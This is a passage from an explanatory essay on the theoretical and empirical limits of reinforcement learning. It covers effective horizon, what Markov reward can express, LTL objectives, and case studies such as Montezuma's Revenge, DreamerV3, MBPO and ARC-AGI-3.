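| Undecidability of planning in POMDPs without a step limit | Computation | Nothing |
| No fast general method for planning in POMDPs with a step limit | Computation | Some PSPACE problems have no polynomial-time solution |
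| Exploration takes longer than regression | Computation | Learning parities is hard when the noise is high |
| A regression program doesn't make reward-seeking easy | Computation | Sufficiently strong encryption exists |

Most experts believe the assumption in the third row, but nobody has proved it. Planning in POMDPs with a step limit has been proved PSPACE-complete, so if the assumption were false, it would be easy, and so would every other problem in PSPACE.

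### How hard are real benchmarks?

The usual objection to all these results is that the worst cases may be rare in practice. The worst case is a poor guide to many of the tasks that researchers use, but people build some worst cases on purpose, such as password prompts, which give no sign of progress toward the right answer.

In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. For the first 50 steps of the game, with three actions available at each step, the general bound from Laidlaw and colleagues allows for about 10^25 steps of experience. DQN and PPO each find the best policy in fewer than 1.5 million steps.

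Laidlaw and colleagues tabulated every state, transition and reward in 155 deterministic benchmark tasks from Atari, the Procgen collection of video games, and simple grid worlds. In 104 of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would give the best average result if all later actions were random. PPO found the best policy within 5 million steps in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

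Their measure of difficulty, the *effective horizon*, builds on this. Consider an algorithm that plans one step at a time. It tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each with m runs of random play, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. With A actions and T steps per episode, it uses T²·A^k·m steps in total, which can be written as T²·A^H, where

H = k + log_A(m).

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy. If the effective horizon is much smaller than T, the agent learns which actions are good from random play long before it has tried every sequence of actions.

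The lock has an effective horizon of about 20, roughly its full length. After a correct first digit, random play opens it only once in 524,288 tries, so the agent would need a huge number of runs to notice that the digit was right. If the lock instead gave one point for each correct digit at the end of the attempt, a correct first digit would raise the average score of random play from 9.5 to 10.5, and the agent could usually detect the difference in a few dozen runs.

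The effective horizon of the first 50 steps of Freeway is at most 10.2, which gives a prediction of up to about 180 million steps. That is over 100 times too many, but far closer to the true number than 10^25. The table compares several predictions of how long PPO takes on the tasks it solves.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation with PPO's actual time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the number of actions and steps | 0.24 | A factor of 7.2 × 10^10 |
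| Numbers of states, actions and steps | 0.26 | A factor of 20 |
| How far ahead the agent must look if it ignores all later rewards | 0.69 | A factor of 110,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | A factor of 31 |
| DQN's actual time | 0.77 | A factor of 2.3 |

The effective horizon therefore ranks the tasks about as well as another deep learning algorithm's results do. It also correctly predicts for 86% of tasks whether PPO will succeed at all, if one chooses the best cut-off after seeing the results.

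Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the idea to random environments by adding a 25% chance at every step that the previous action would be repeated. An agent could still approximately solve more than half of the tasks by choosing the best action as if all later actions would be random. The researchers also built SQIRL, an algorithm that explores only at random and looks only a few steps ahead. It did as well as PPO and DQN in 85% of the tasks that both solved, and it never solved a task that both had failed.

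These results support the reply for many benchmarks but not all. PPO failed to find the best policy in 60 of the 155 deterministic tasks, and DQN also failed in 36 of those. Benchmarks are also not a random sample of tasks, since researchers have little use for a benchmark on which no algorithm makes progress.

The effective horizon measures how hard a task is for agents that explore at random, so it is also not a lower bound for every agent. The chain and the lock both have an effective horizon of about 20, because in each only one sequence of 20 actions earns a reward. A recording agent solves the chain quickly, but no agent can do the same with the lock. A long effective horizon may therefore reflect a weakness of random exploration that another design would avoid.

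The measure also ignores generalization between similar states, as Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) found that this kind of omission matters a great deal. It tested measures calculated from a table of the environment, such as how long it takes to get from one state to another and how much worse the second-best action is. These measures alone predicted deep agents' performance poorly. The same task could be much harder or easier depending on whether the agent saw a short list of numbers or an image. Both versions have the same table, so any measure based on the table alone gives them the same score.

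## Are there goals that no learning agent can be guaranteed to reach?

For ordinary rewards in a finite MDP, there is an upper bound on how much experience an agent needs, though it may be huge. No such bound exists for the goal "never leave the safe region", whatever the agent's design. Some other goals can't be described by any reward of the usual kind, so the difficulty arises before learning starts.

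### Either way round, but no turning back

Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked which tasks such a reward can describe. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. The policies are deterministic and memoryless. A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same value from the start state and every other policy has a lower one. It captures a ranking if the policies' values, or the trajectories' total rewards, follow the same order. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

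In a summary of the paper for DeepMind's website, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that should go all the way round an obstacle, clockwise or anticlockwise. Suppose its path is a ring of ten positions and it can go left or right at each. The only acceptable policies are "always left" and "always right".

Now suppose that some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. A robot that always goes left passes through every position. If going right were better at any of them, "always left" would not be optimal. Left is therefore a best action everywhere, and by the same argument so is right. Any policy that takes a best action in every state is optimal, so all 1,024 policies are optimal, including one that steps back and forth between two positions forever. Therefore, no Markov reward can make only the two acceptable policies optimal.

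Letting the acceptable policies differ in value doesn't help. If "always right" is worth less than "always left", then switching to left at some single position must give a policy that is worth more than "always right" but is unacceptable.

This limits what the reward can describe, not what the robot can do. A designer who would accept either direction can reward only going left. More generally, anyone who knows one acceptable policy can make it optimal by giving a reward of 1 for its action in each state and 0 for any other, although the reward then spells out what the agent should do in every state.

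Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a full description of the environment and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it calculates how often each policy visits each state, giving later visits less weight. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so the requirements become linear equations and inequalities with the rewards as unknowns. The acceptable policies must have equal values, and any unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single state must be worth less by some margin. Linear programming finds the largest possible margin, and if that is 0, no reward works. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A reward found this way may not work in other environments, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but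 no single reward that works in all of them.

The researchers ran this algorithm on random environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Fewer sets had one when the acceptable policies were less alike. So inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples, although a random set of policies is probably not much like a goal a person would choose.

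### When is a reward enough?

The usual reply is that the reward or the state should include more of the history. For the robot, adding one bit to the state to record its last move is enough, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for repeating that move and 0 for reversing it. Going round in either direction then earns the maximum reward, and every reversal reduces the total.

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing expected total reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove exactly which conditions it requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries whose prizes are histories. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Given any two lotteries, one must be preferred or they must be equally good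 (completeness). If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C (transitivity). A preference between A and B must stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery C (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity).

These four axioms guarantee that every history h has a utility u(h), and the reward for each step can be the change in utility it brings. However, that reward may depend on the whole history. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Putting the same step t in front of two histories A and B must multiply the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

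u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

Then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) is the same for every A, so it can serve as the reward for t, with γ(t) as the discount.

The ring task breaks the fifth axiom. Let A be moving right from some position and B be moving left from it. If the robot arrived by moving right, A is better, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). If it arrived by moving left, B is better, so u(A) must be less than u(B). Recording the last move in the state removes the contradiction, because the two arrivals then count as different states.

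Some goals violate other axioms. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while averaging at most one accident a year. Plan A makes 10 deliveries a day with no accidents, and plan B makes 20 a day with two accidents a year. A is better, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides between following the plan and leaving the robot parked. B then averages 10 deliveries a day and one accident a year, which is allowed, and A averages only 5 deliveries a day. B is now better, so the goal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that such constraints can also violate continuity.

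*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis also excludes goals with incomparable values, where two outcomes are not equally good but neither is better. Such goals would violate completeness.

When a goal penalizes risk, the best action can also depend on earlier rewards. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the goal is to maximize the average total minus more than twice its variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A memoryless policy can't do this, but if the state records the first reward, an ordinary reward can make the policy optimal.

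### A risk of one in a million

Even when we can state a goal exactly, it may be impossible to guarantee that an agent will learn to reach it. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for stating goals about endless sequences of states, with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, the goal "never leave the safe region" can be written as the formula "always safe". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives examples from standard control tasks, such as "eventually always up" for a pendulum that the agent must swing up and balance. A policy's score is the probability that the sequence it produces satisfies the formula.

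Suppose an agent in the safe region has two actions. One never leaves the region, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance per step of leaving it for good. If the agent tries the risky action 10,000 times, it has about a 99% chance (0.999999^10,000) of seeing no exit. But the probability of staying safe for n steps with that action is 0.999999^n, which goes to 0 as n grows, so repeating it forever scores 0, while repeating the safe action forever scores 1.

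More data would help with this risk, but no fixed amount is enough for every risk. Suppose two environments differ only in which action is risky, and the risk per step is p. An algorithm takes N samples and then returns a policy.

1. Whatever the algorithm tries, it sees no exit with probability at least (1 − p)^N.
2. If it sees no exit, its data contain nothing that settles which environment it is in.
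3. To stay safe forever, a policy must eventually stop taking the risky action, which means taking only the other one from then on. No policy can do this in both environments, so its two chances of success add up to at most 1, as with the two doors.
4. In at least one environment, the algorithm therefore returns a policy with a chance of success of 1/2 or less with probability at least (1 − p)^N / 2.

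If the algorithm is to avoid such policies with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is below 1/2, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 5%, this is about 2.3 million samples if p is one in a million, and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Since p can be as small as we like, no N is large enough for every case.

This argument is slightly adapted from Yang and colleagues. In their version, both actions eventually leave the starting state, one for a good state and the other for a bad one. The result holds even if the algorithm has a simulator. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer a guarantee for an LTL goal with a fixed number of samples unless some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a sequence satisfies the goal. "Stay safe for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, while "always safe" and "eventually reach the goal" do not. Alur, Bansal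 and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no algorithm has such a guarantee for staying safe or for reaching a goal. These results rule out a guarantee that covers all environments, but an agent can still succeed in a particular one.

Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms for LTL goals, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed for a 90% chance of learning a nearly optimal policy. The formula above gives a minimum of 16 samples at p = 0.1 and 1,609 at p = 0.001.

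### Why discounting hides the mistake

With discounted reward, choosing the risky action costs almost nothing. If the agent earns 1 for each step in the safe region and 0 outside it, the value of always taking the risky action, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

At γ = 0.99 and p = one in a million, this is 0.9999. The table compares several goals.

| Goal | Score of the safe action | Score of the risky action |
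|---|---|---|
| Stay safe for 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.999 |
| Stay safe for a million steps | 1 | 0.37 |
| Discounted safe time, γ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Discounted safe time, γ = 0.999999 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Long-run average of safe time | 1 | 0 |
| Stay safe forever | 1 | 0 |

This is why a fixed amount of experience can be enough for discounted reward. At γ = 0.99, the risky action loses more than 0.01 only if p is above about one in 10,000, and trying each action about 45,000 times would give the agent a 99% chance of detecting a risk that large. The agent might miss a smaller risk, but this would lower its score by at most 0.01.

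But a goal that leaves out small risks is no longer "never leave". Suppose an agent can either try to enter a perfectly safe shelter, with a 1% chance of failing to get in, or stay where it is, with a one-in-a-million risk at each step. Trying to enter gives a 99% chance of lasting safety, and staying gives none. Yet an agent that discounts at γ = 0.99 values the shelter at about 0.99 and staying at 0.9999, so it stays. A discount factor above about 0.9999 would reverse this choice, but a smaller risk per step would require an even higher one.

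Alur and colleagues prove that this can't be fixed by choosing a better reward. For the goal of eventually reaching a given state, there is an environment with unknown probabilities where, for every discounted reward, some values of those probabilities make a wrong policy optimal. This is true even if the reward depends on the whole history, and they note that the same proof works for safety. Enlarging the state, which solved the ring task, therefore doesn't help here.

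One way to regain a guarantee is to know more about the environment. If the agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a million, it can try each action 4.6 million times and have only a 1% chance of missing a possible exit. Another way is to accept a goal with a time limit. Yang and colleagues also mention an algorithm that returns a policy together with a bound on its error, though the bound may be 1, which is uninformative.

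### Learning in the limit

An agent can learn such goals if it has no deadline for learning them. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves this for all LTL goals and the broader class of *ω-regular* goals, in finite environments where the agent sees the state.

The proof first turns the goal into a long-run average reward, which may have to depend on earlier steps. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit has no effect on a long-run average, so with a Markov reward, a car that never visits can get the same average reward as one that visits once and otherwise drives the same way. A *reward machine* solves this by keeping a small internal state, which here records whether the car has visited never, once or more than once. It gives a reward of 1 per step only while the car has visited exactly once. The paper constructs a reward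 machine for every ω-regular goal, without using the environment's probabilities, such that any policy that maximizes the average reward also maximizes the chance of reaching the goal.

The next step is to learn a policy with the best average reward, which the algorithm does in stages. At stage k, it solves the discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k to within 1/k of the best total, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These probabilities add up to less than 2, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The discounted goal gets closer to the average-reward goal as k grows, and an environment with finitely many states has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. So with probability 1, every policy the algorithm returns from some stage on is exactly optimal.

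In the safe-region example, if each safe step earns a reward of 1 and p is one in a million, always taking the risky action is still accurate enough at stage 100. From stage 101 on, the algorithm can return that policy only if the stage fails. If p is one in a billion, this holds only from stage 1,001 on. Since the agent doesn't know p, it can't tell whether it has reached that stage.

The algorithm also needs a simulator, where leaving the safe region during training does no harm. An agent that cannot restart could leave the region for good before it learned which action was safe.

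### Automata that can't be turned directly into rewards

Researchers usually turn an LTL goal into rewards by first translating it into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads what happens at each step. The learner sees both the environment's state and the automaton's state, and its reward depends only on what the automaton does. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this method can't work for every *Rabin automaton*, a common type. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of state sets, each made up of a red set and a green set. It accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, the sequence visits the red states only finitely often and some green state infinitely often.

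One of their example automata has two states and accepts a sequence if it eventually contains only a's or only b's. Suppose an agent can choose a or b freely at each step. "Always a" and "always b" both satisfy the goal, so a correct reward must make both optimal. With discounted, average or total reward, a policy that chooses at random between two optimal policies at every step is also optimal. But that policy produces both letters infinitely often, so the automaton rejects it. The argument is similar to the one for the ring, where no reward could make two policies optimal without also making their mixtures optimal.

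The same goal can be translated correctly into rewards using a different automaton. Hahn and colleagues give one with three states, including an extra state that is visited infinitely often only if the sequence switches between a and b forever. It is a *parity automaton*, which ranks its states and accepts or rejects a sequence according to the highest rank that keeps recurring. Parity automata have a correct translation that needs no further memory. So do *good-for-MDPs Büchi automata*, which accept a sequence if it visits certain states infinitely often, and which can express every ω-regular goal. These translations have settings, such as a discount factor, whose right values depend on the environment, so they don't provide the finite-sample guarantee that Yang and colleagues ruled out.

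Extra memory can also make Rabin automata work. The construction in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* starts from a Rabin automaton, but its reward machine also records every transition seen so far. This can make the reward machine very large, because the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of possible transitions.

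## What does it show when every agent tested has failed?

The failure of every agent tested is much weaker evidence than it sounds that all agents fail, even when none of those tested came close to succeeding. An experiment covers only the agents that somebody ran, while a theorem can also cover agents that nobody has built.

### Ten failures in ten runs

Suppose a team trains the same agent ten times, changing only the random seed, and it fails every time. If the agent succeeds in a fraction p of all such runs, ten independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^10, which is below 5% when p is above about 26%. The team can rule out a success rate above about 26% at the 95% confidence level. It can't rule out a rate of 20%, which would produce ten straight failures about 11% of the time.

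| Number of runs, all failures | Highest success rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |

To get the limit below 1%, the team would need 299 failed runs.

These limits apply only to one algorithm with one set of settings, one piece of code and one training budget. They don't apply to the same algorithm with a different learning rate, let alone to a different design. Testing many designs helps less than one might hope, because researchers try variants of methods that already work elsewhere rather than a random sample of all possible designs, and those variants often share a weakness. For example, if 50 variants of ε-greedy each spend 1,000 episodes on the 20-state chain, there is a 95% chance that none finds the reward, although a recording agent finds it by the 21st episode.

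One agent's success refutes the claim that all agents fail at a task only if that agent faced the same task. Often it didn't, since it may have had more training, a different reward or an easier version of the environment. Similarly, an agent that has always succeeded may still fail. KataGo looked unbeatable until researchers trained opponents specifically against it.

### Bad luck and bugs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes training an agent to balance a simulated pendulum, one of the easiest control tasks in common use. Irpan ran the training ten times, changing only the random seed, and three runs failed. If the true failure rate is 30%, about one in 37 teams that ran only three seeds would see every run fail.

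He did those ten runs after fixing his bugs. He had expected to reproduce the published algorithm in two or three weeks, but the bugs made it take six. He notes that when an agent does no better than random, he can't tell whether the cause is a bug, poor settings or bad luck. Failure on a hard task is therefore poor evidence about the task if the agent has never succeeded at anything, so it helps to show first that the same code can solve an easier one.

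Irpan also summarizes *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* by Henderson and colleagues, which found that different implementations of the same algorithm performed differently on the same task, even with the same settings. Five random seeds, a common number to report, may not be enough to show that two methods differ. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant could also change the results considerably. The task can't explain this, because the multiplication leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

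### Testing one ability at a time

Even a reliable failure doesn't show which ability the agent lacks. In 2019, Ian Osband and colleagues at DeepMind released *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, or bsuite, a collection of small tasks that each test mainly one ability, such as exploration, memory or coping with noise. Most tasks come in a range of difficulties, so a researcher can see where an agent starts to fail.

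One of the exploration tasks, Deep Sea, is a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step, moving left or right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and the agent reaches it only by moving right every time. Each move right carries a small penalty, so an agent that hasn't found the reward learns to go left. An agent that chooses at random finds the reward about once in 2^N episodes. One of the memory tasks is much like the T-maze, with N steps between the cue and the choice.

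Among the agents Osband and colleagues compared, a recurrent agent did well on the memory tasks but failed at Deep Sea. *Bootstrapped DQN*, which keeps several value estimates and follows one of them for a whole episode, did well at Deep Sea but failed on the memory tasks. If we had tested only the recurrent agent on Deep Sea and only bootstrapped DQN on the memory tasks, every agent tested would have failed, even though the other agent could handle the task in each case.

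The suite is less informative about tasks that need several abilities at once. An agent that passes the memory and exploration tests separately may still fail when it has to explore to find the cue.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a rolling skull to reach a key, which earns the first points. Almost any mistake on the way is fatal. In DeepMind's 2015 DQN results, the agent scored 0 after the equivalent of 38 days of play. A professional human tester scored 4,367.

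| Agent | Average score | Experience | What helped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 0 | 200 million frames | Nothing beyond the screen and the game's rewards |
| Random network distillation (2018) | 8,152 | 2 billion frames | A bonus reward for unfamiliar screens |
| Go-Explore (2019) | Over 43,000 | Billions of frames | Returning to saved game states during training |
| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 | Tens of billions of frames | Bonuses for novelty, memory, and a learned choice of how much to explore |

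Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It restores the game to one of them, acts at random from there and adds any new situations to the archive. Because it restores the game directly, it doesn't have to get past the ladders and the skull again before each new attempt. Afterwards, it trains a policy to reproduce the best routes it found, with some randomness added to the game so that memorizing the exact sequence of moves isn't enough.

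Restoring a saved state is easy in a video game but impossible for most robots. A later version of Go-Explore returned to earlier situations by playing its way there, and it also far exceeded the human score. Its designers chose the information that version used to divide the game into situations, such as which room the player was in and which keys he held.

Agent57, which didn't restore saved states, was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection, with separate training for each game. It needed about 78 billion frames to beat the benchmark on the last game, equal to about 41 years of continuous play and 390 times as many frames as DQN used. In 2022, a successor called MEME beat the benchmark on all 57 games with 390 million frames, about twice as many as DQN used. MEME's success suggests that design mattered a great deal, whereas Agent57's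 could have come mostly from the amount of training.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

To mine a diamond in *Minecraft*, a player has to obtain a series of other items first, from logs and planks to an iron pickaxe. The 2019 MineRL competition challenged entrants to train an agent to do this with at most 8 million steps of experience and four days on one machine. They could also use many recordings of human play. No entry found a diamond. In 2022, OpenAI reported an agent that found one after learning from about 70,000 hours of online video.

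Danijar Hafner and colleagues then succeeded without human examples. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a model of its environment and practises on futures the model predicts. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), they reported that every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, which is 12.5 times the competition's limit. At *Minecraft*'s 20 steps per second, 100 million steps is about 58 days of play.

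The researchers also made the task easier. In each episode, the agent received a reward the first time it obtained each of 12 items, so it could start learning before it found a diamond. It could craft an item with a single action. The researchers made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because a policy that picks actions at random is very unlikely to hold a button down for hundreds of steps. Each episode lasted at most 30 minutes. Finding a diamond at some point in training is also an easier standard than finding one in most episodes.

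DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds from scratch, which refutes the claim that no agent can. But it had far more experience than the competition's rules allowed, so the result doesn't show that an agent can do it under those rules.

### Networks with a thousand layers

Sometimes a whole field barely varies a particular setting. Reinforcement learning agents, for example, have typically used networks with only a few layers, while networks for language and vision grew to hundreds. Irpan quotes Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, on techniques from supervised learning: "Your ResNets, batchnorms, or very deep networks have no power here." Karpathy's reason was that reinforcement learning gives the network too little feedback to learn from.

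In 2025, Kevin Wang and colleagues tested networks with up to 1,024 layers in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. Their agents controlled simulated robots and had to reach given goals without demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. Greater depth improved performance 2- to 50-fold, depending on the task. A simulated humanoid threw itself towards its goal when its network had 4 layers, but walked there upright with 16. In a maze, a much deeper network learned to vault over a wall.

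These networks used residual connections, the main feature of the ResNets in Karpathy's comment. But the researchers also used contrastive learning, in which the network learns to distinguish states that really followed an action from states from elsewhere in its experience. This gives it feedback on every step, even if the robot never reaches the goal. Adding depth barely helped the conventional value-based methods they tested, so Karpathy may have been right about the methods of his time. The improvement came from changing the depth and the learning signal together, and researchers who changed only one could easily have missed it.

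### Two benchmarks, opposite results

Other failures were found so recently that it isn't clear how far they extend. A *Dyna-style* agent learns a model of its environment, then trains on both real transitions and transitions generated by the model. One popular example, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), adds generated transitions to the training data of a model-free agent called Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). By default, they make up 95% of each training batch.

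*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) compared MBPO and SAC on simulated robots from OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both benchmarks use the same physics engine and have similar tasks, such as making a humanoid walk. On six Gym tasks, MBPO did as well as SAC or better. On six of 15 Control Suite tasks, MBPO never improved on its random starting policy, while SAC learned with the same settings. The researchers ran six seeds per task. A second Dyna-style agent, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), failed on the same six tasks, and it too learned well once they removed the imagined data.

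Comparing each agent with a modified version of itself is much more informative than a failed run alone. SAC succeeds, so the tasks can be learned within the budget. MBPO without its imagined data is just SAC, so the imagined data must be stopping MBPO from learning.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then searched for better settings, trying 174 configurations in 441 runs on tasks where a simulated hopper or humanoid has to stand up. They varied the model's size and learning rate, how often it was retrained and how much imagined data it produced. No configuration worked consistently. On the hopper task, the best run briefly reached a return of 93 and then collapsed, whereas SAC averaged 300 after 50,000 steps.

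With so many runs, the researchers would have noticed a configuration that worked almost every time. But they ran each configuration at most three times per task, so they could have missed one that worked half the time, since it would fail three times in a row one time in eight.

They also asked whether the gap between the benchmarks was fundamental or whether modern techniques could close it. They answered "yes they are fundamental, and no we cannot", but closed most of the gap later the same year.

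### What the search had left out

In their follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil examined how MBPO's model learns. The model predicts both the reward and the change in the robot's state, and training reduces the combined error. In the Control Suite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, while some parts of the state vary much more. Suppose a joint's speed changes by about 10 per step and the reward varies by about 0.1. With a squared-error loss, a 1% error in the speed adds as much to the loss as missing the variation in the reward entirely, so training puts little weight on predicting the reward accurately.

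On the humanoid task, the model predicted rewards close to 0 even where the real ones were much higher. Most of the training data came from this model, so the agent learned that nothing it did would bring much reward. Rescaling the states and rewards to similar ranges fixed the predictions, and the agent began to learn the task.

It still did worse than SAC. The model was predicting the *difference* between the current state and the next one, which is common practice, but in this task it made the predictions very uncertain. The researchers had the model predict the next state directly instead. Neither change was enough by itself. With both, MBPO outperformed SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed, and it still did well in Gym. (The follow-up counts seven earlier failures, where the first paper counts six.)

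One of the five tasks was making a humanoid stand, on which all 81 configurations in the earlier search had failed. The researchers had searched carefully, varying the model's size and how it trained, but they had not varied what it predicted or on what scale, so every configuration shared the same two faults.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested two descendants of MBPO that discard or penalize imagined data when the model is uncertain. Both failed on the humanoid task without the repair and learned with it. All three methods had the same problem, so their failures are not independent evidence against Dyna-style learning.

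The repaired agent still fails on two hopper tasks. Removing the hopper's contact sensor, whose readings jump when the foot touches the ground, let the agent match SAC on one task but not the other. The researchers suspect that the model represents such jumps poorly. SAC learns both tasks, so the failures show a weakness in the repaired agent, not that the tasks are impossible.

The later repair makes one of the earlier experiments harder to interpret. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had replaced MBPO's learned model with the simulator, so that its imagined transitions were exactly right. MBPO then learned on some tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of six tasks it still didn't learn consistently faster than SAC. They took this as evidence that model errors were only part of the problem. But the repair changed only the learned model, and MBPO then beat SAC on most of the tasks where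 it had failed. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

Neither paper supports a claim about all Dyna-style agents. DreamerV3 also learns from imagined data and does very well in the Control Suite.

Tasks with similar names can also differ enough to change whether an agent learns them. Gym typically ends an episode early in certain situations, while the Control Suite doesn't. In an earlier study by Voelcker and colleagues, removing only these early endings from Gym's hopper task made MBPO fail, although ALM still learned.

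### A known answer that training misses

In the Dyna experiments, SAC's success showed that a good policy existed. Researchers can show this more directly by using a task small enough that they can work out the best policy themselves. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) does this for *decision trees*, policies that choose an action based on the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. People can read and check a small tree, which is useful in fields such as medicine.

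Their world has four cells in a square, with the goal at the bottom right. The best small tree checks only whether the agent is in the left half. If so, the agent goes right, and otherwise it goes down. This leads to the goal from any cell.

To make the agent learn a decision tree, the method hides the agent's position. The agent can move, or it can ask a question such as "am I in the left half?" and see the answer. Each question brings a fixed reward, and each move erases the answers. The agent must choose its next action using only the answers it currently has, so its questions and moves form a tree. Kohler and colleagues calculated that the one-question tree is the best deterministic policy of this kind whenever the reward for asking is between 0 and 1.

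Six algorithms, including Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, were trained with 100 different rewards for asking and 100 seeds for each. The most common result was a tree with no questions that always moved in the same direction, which can't reach the goal from some cells.

For one of these rewards, 0.5, they also tried a wide range of settings, running each ten times for a million steps. Q-learning found the best tree in only 3% of runs. When the agent could see its position and didn't have to produce a tree, the same algorithm found the best policy in 50% of runs. Many of the settings were therefore poor even for the easy version, so comparing the two figures is more informative than looking at either one alone.

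Hiding the position makes learning harder because, as in the Newcomblike problems, the value of an action depends on the agent's policy. The policy affects which cell the agent is probably in, and therefore the value of acting without an answer. In the top right cell, it would do best to go down at once, but in the top left, going down at once leads to a cell from which it must then go right. The agent can't tell these cells apart before it asks, so improving its behaviour in one may make it worse in another.

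Kohler and colleagues tested this explanation on the task of sorting four points into two classes. In this task, the agent's actions don't affect which point it sees next, and the problem is equivalent to one in which nothing relevant is hidden. The same kinds of algorithm consistently found the best tree.

A good tree plainly exists, so the result concerns training methods. If the agent can ask only about the left half and the lower half, there are nine possible sets of answers and six actions, which gives about 10 million deterministic policies. A computer that knew the rules could check them all. Checking every policy quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. Kohler and colleagues recommend other approaches, such as training a neural network first and then fitting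 a tree to its behaviour.

At Q-learning's 3% success rate, ten runs would all fail 74% of the time. A team that stopped after ten runs could easily have concluded that Q-learning never finds the tree.

### The software around the model

Language models have made the fastest recent progress on unfamiliar games, but they differ from the other agents in this section. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of text and other data before the test, and their weights don't change while they play. They learn about a new game only through what they can still see or have written down. Whether a system keeps that information depends partly on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game.

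*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based games that come with no instructions, so the agent has to discover the controls, the rules and how to win. People can solve all the games. The score measures how few actions the agent needs compared with people, not the percentage of games solved. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model failed. The best score, after a later rescoring, was 0.50%.

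In July, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarize old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

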